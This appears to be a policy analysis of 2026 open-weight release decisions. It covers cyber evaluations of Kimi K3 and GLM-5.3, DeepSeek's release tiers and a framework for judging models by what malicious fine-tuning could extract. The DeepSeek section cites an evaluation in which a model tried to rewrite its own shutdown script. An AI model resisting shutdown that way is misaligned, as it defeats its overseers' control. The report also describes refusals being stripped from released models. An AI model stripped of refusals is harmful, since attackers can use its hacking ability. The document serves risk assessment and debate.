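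Inkling was a fairly easy release decision because Thinking Machines did not consider it one of the most capable models. The company's reasoning would not apply to a model that was more capable than every other open-weight model in a dangerous field.

### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that GLM-5.2, which Z.AI released on 16 June 2026, was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time (*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026). Like AISI, CAISI found the model's hacking skills similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6. The model's results on safeguards were mixed. The report is dated 8 July, 22 days after the release, so it could help defenders prepare but could not affect the decision to release the model.

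Government evaluators were quicker with Moonshot's Kimi K3. Moonshot made the model available on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July. In one test, models had to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, with credit for partial progress. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 24%. Kimi K3 never ran code of its choice on the target, while the leading US models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

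Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average in the simulated 32-step attack against a company network, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the leading US models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. With so few attempts, the true success rate could be anywhere from below 1% to about 45%.

UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the tasks, so refusals did not lower its scores. To measure the closed models' full ability, the evaluators switched off the safeguards around them, which ordinary users cannot do. An attacker who has access only to the guarded versions of the closed models may therefore gain more from Kimi K3 than its distance behind the US models suggests.

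Three weeks later, on 14 August, Z.AI announced GLM-5.3, which it had trained specifically to find security flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Z.AI also ran several models on the browser test that the governments had used for Kimi K3, and only Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did better than GLM-5.3.

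Z.AI considered these skills risky enough to delay releasing the weights for two weeks while it tested the model and strengthened its safeguards. Selected security partners could use the model during that time. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* reports that the company at first limited the most sensitive functions to partners and verified users. Z.AI then published all 320 billion weights under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts these temporary restrictions with lasting ones at OpenAI and Anthropic, where organisations must register to use the models that are best at exploiting flaws.

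Within about a month of the release, a start-up was marketing a version of GLM-5.3 without refusals, so any work Z.AI did on refusals during the two-week delay was soon undone. The delay could still have been useful if it gave partners time to fix flaws, or if Z.AI was prepared to cancel the release because of the test results.

GLM-5.3 exploited known browser flaws in 12% of attempts in a test by Anthropic, which competes with Z.AI and would benefit from restrictions on open weights. Z.AI had a product to promote and chose which tests to publicise. The 84.5% and 12% figures are compatible, since finding a flaw is usually easier than turning it into a working attack. Because the weights are public, researchers with no stake in either company can run similar tests.

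Measurements of how easily a capability can be recovered are of little use for assessing GLM-5.3. Z.AI deliberately trained the capability into the model and then released it, so an attacker had at most some refusals to remove. People disagreed instead about whether attackers or defenders would gain more from the model.

### DeepSeek's release tiers

On 3 December 2026, the Chinese developer DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy on severe risks, which for the first time set out when it would withhold a model's weights. By the next day the document was no longer on the company's website, according to 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026). The fullest description comes from 程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*. DeepSeek would place each model in one of three tiers:

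| Tier | How the model compares with others | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Routine safety evaluation |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | Analysis of how close the model is to unacceptable harm, strict safeguards, and approval by an internal ethics committee |
| L3 | At least equal to the leading closed models | As for L2, and the analysis must show a safety margin, which DeepSeek records internally |

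DeepSeek would assign a model separate tiers for cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control. A model could therefore be in L1 for chemical and biological risks but L3 for cyberattacks. 赵 (2026) reports in *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”* that a model's overall ranking among AI models would not affect its tiers.

The boundaries between tiers move as other companies release models. Suppose the strongest open-weight model scores 60 on a hacking test, the leading closed model scores 80, and DeepSeek's candidate scores 70, which puts it in L2. If a competitor then publishes the weights of a model that scores 75, the candidate drops to L1 and needs only a routine evaluation. DeepSeek would also record how much each release adds to existing risk and to the cumulative total, which could reveal a series of small increases that the tiers don't show.

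Each evaluation would assess what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available safeguards reduce the risk enough. A model's tendencies matter for accidents, but they are weak evidence about deliberate misuse of open weights, because an attacker can train the model not to refuse.

DeepSeek would test every model intended for open release with the safeguards of its online service switched off. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) cites an evaluation by Concordia AI in which a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of trials without those safeguards and 12% with them. Such a test leaves the model's refusal training in place, so to estimate the capability ceiling, DeepSeek would also have to retrain or edit the model, as OpenAI and Thinking Machines did with theirs.

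The safety margin for L3 has to allow for attacks that nobody has tried yet. If DeepSeek set its limit at 70 points and the highest score in its tests were 62, the eight-point margin could be too small, because two ways of removing refusals from Llama 8B gave results 20 points apart. 程 calls quantifying the margin one of the main tests of the policy. Outsiders would find it hard to check how DeepSeek does this, though it promises to publish a summary of its results and its reasons for each release.

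If the remaining risk is too high, DeepSeek may pause the release, switch to another version of the model or remove the dangerous capability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026). 观察者网 reports that Alibaba and Tencent have also announced plans to make their advanced models worse at cyberattacks. Removing a capability is the least dependable of these options, given how unlearning and Moonshot's filtering for Kimi K3.1 Pro have performed.

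### Judging a model by what an attacker could extract

The framework that Concordia AI and Z.AI published in November 2026 covers the retraining that DeepSeek's tests leave out. Tse and colleagues argue that a developer can assess a closed model as it will run, with filters and monitoring in place, but should assess an open-weight model by what a well-resourced actor could extract from it through fine-tuning. This actor would have technical expertise, private data, and as much money and computing power as a developer's own team. The attacker in the gpt-oss study was weaker and could not have built such a model from scratch.

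Few attackers have those resources, but ordinary users can download models that a professional team has modified, so a developer that tested only against amateurs would underestimate the danger.

Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones. In the green zone, a developer can publish the weights because even a maliciously fine-tuned version would pose a broadly acceptable risk. In the yellow zone, the developer should open access in stages or restrict it, for example to vetted researchers. In the red zone, the developer should suspend the release. An open-weight model should count as too dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed model, because closed models have extra protection.

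The capability ceiling is central to this approach, and Tse and colleagues call worst-case tests with malicious fine-tuning a necessary step. The highest score testers reach is only a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve, although Tse and colleagues describe such tests as giving upper bounds. They do acknowledge that estimates of the remaining risk are less certain for open-weight models, and they want developers to report that uncertainty.

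A model's zone also depends on where people will use it, who might misuse it and how well society can cope. The same model could be acceptable where organisations update their software promptly and DNA suppliers screen their orders, but unacceptable elsewhere. These criteria are difficult to apply to open weights, which reach well-prepared and badly prepared places at the same time.

Tse and colleagues recommend lighter checks for models well below the best closed ones. But AISI estimates that open-weight models are only four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking, so a capability that required the most thorough testing in January could qualify for lighter checks before the end of the year, even if defenders had done little in the meantime. To guard against this, the framework includes periodic reviews of whether cumulative progress has changed the right threshold for release.

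The framework presents GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release. Z.AI is one of the framework's two authors, so this is partly a company's account of its own conduct. The account mentions vetted partners and safety evaluations, but it doesn't mention any attempt to make the model as dangerous as possible, a step the framework calls necessary.

### The disagreement over publishing weights

Some people would withhold a model's weights unless worst-case tests show that the model is safe, because safeguards are easy to remove and release is irreversible. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*, written about the earlier model V3.2, argues on these grounds that developers must detect a dangerous capability before release. It cites the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5, which was found after release to be able to produce child sexual abuse material. Copies kept circulating after the original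 was taken down. The article accepts that V3.2 was probably not capable enough to be dangerous, so it argues for testing every model, not for withholding V3.2.

People with this view could support a release if independent testers with a large, stated budget modified the model in many different ways and its unsafe capabilities stayed far below the level of concern. A score just below that level should not persuade them, because the next attack might recover more. They might also accept a safeguard that cost about as much to remove as training the capability into another public model. Data filtering comes closest to that standard for specialist facts, but has not come close for hacking.

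Z.AI argues that open models help defenders, and Axios quotes it as saying that a world with open attack surfaces must also have "an open shield". The company says its models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them serious or critical, including some in the Linux kernel. It offers to scan open-source projects for bugs. When Hugging Face investigated a breach involving OpenAI's models, guardrails on the leading US models blocked its requests, so it used Z.AI's GLM-5.2. But attackers benefit too, and researchers at the security company Dream found that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government.

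Individual cases like these cannot show which side gains more. A better measurement would compare how fast attackers and defenders can act when both have the model. Suppose attackers need two days to exploit a newly discovered flaw, while most organisations take 30 days to install the fix. A model that finds flaws faster would then leave many systems exposed for four weeks at a time, even if it also wrote every fix. Thinking Machines, which favours open weights, accepts that attackers could exploit large numbers of unpatched systems this way. If defenders usually finished first, hacking would be a weaker reason to withhold weights.

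Defenders might also get most of the benefit without open weights, through the registration schemes that OpenAI and Anthropic run. Researchers could test this by counting how many legitimate defenders these schemes reject or delay, and how often closed models refuse requests from those admitted. Hugging Face's experience suggests that at least some defenders run into these problems.

Other arguments for openness concern who can study, adapt and govern AI, and have little to do with computer security. Thinking Machines fears that without strong open-weight models, the expertise to train and run AI will be concentrated in a few companies, leaving everyone else less able to understand or govern it. Tse and colleagues add that openness benefits research and poorer countries that want to adapt advanced AI to their own needs.

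Tests of dangerous capability cannot refute these arguments, because a model can be dangerous and still spread power more widely. Evidence could weaken them if it showed that researchers and small companies can do nearly all of the same work through controlled access, including fine-tuning on the developer's servers. The concern about power would partly remain, since the developer could still change the terms or close the service.

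A writer for Lawfare doubts that withholding weights can work at all, calling the effort to keep dangerous models from bad actors an unwinnable battle. The writer urges governments to strengthen their defences for a time when anyone can run a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos 5 on a desktop computer. This argument is weaker the longer attackers would take to find a substitute for a withheld model, because defenders could make use of a year's delay even if attackers eventually found one.

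Supporters of staged release want to use such a delay to gather evidence. Thinking Machines suggests stages of monitored online access, fine-tuning on the developer's own servers and early access for vetted defenders, widening access at each stage only if the evidence supports it. Monitoring can reveal kinds of misuse that did not appear in laboratory tests, while the developer can still shut the service down. Thinking Machines acknowledges that every stage also gives more potential misusers access, and that the stages have to be short because AI advances so quickly.

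The case for staging would be stronger if developers reported what each stage changed. For GLM-5.3, that would mean reporting how many serious flaws Z.AI's partners found, how many of the fixes people had installed before the weights came out, and which results would have led the company to cancel the release. If early stages never change a developer's plans and defenders fix little in the meantime, staging only postpones the release.
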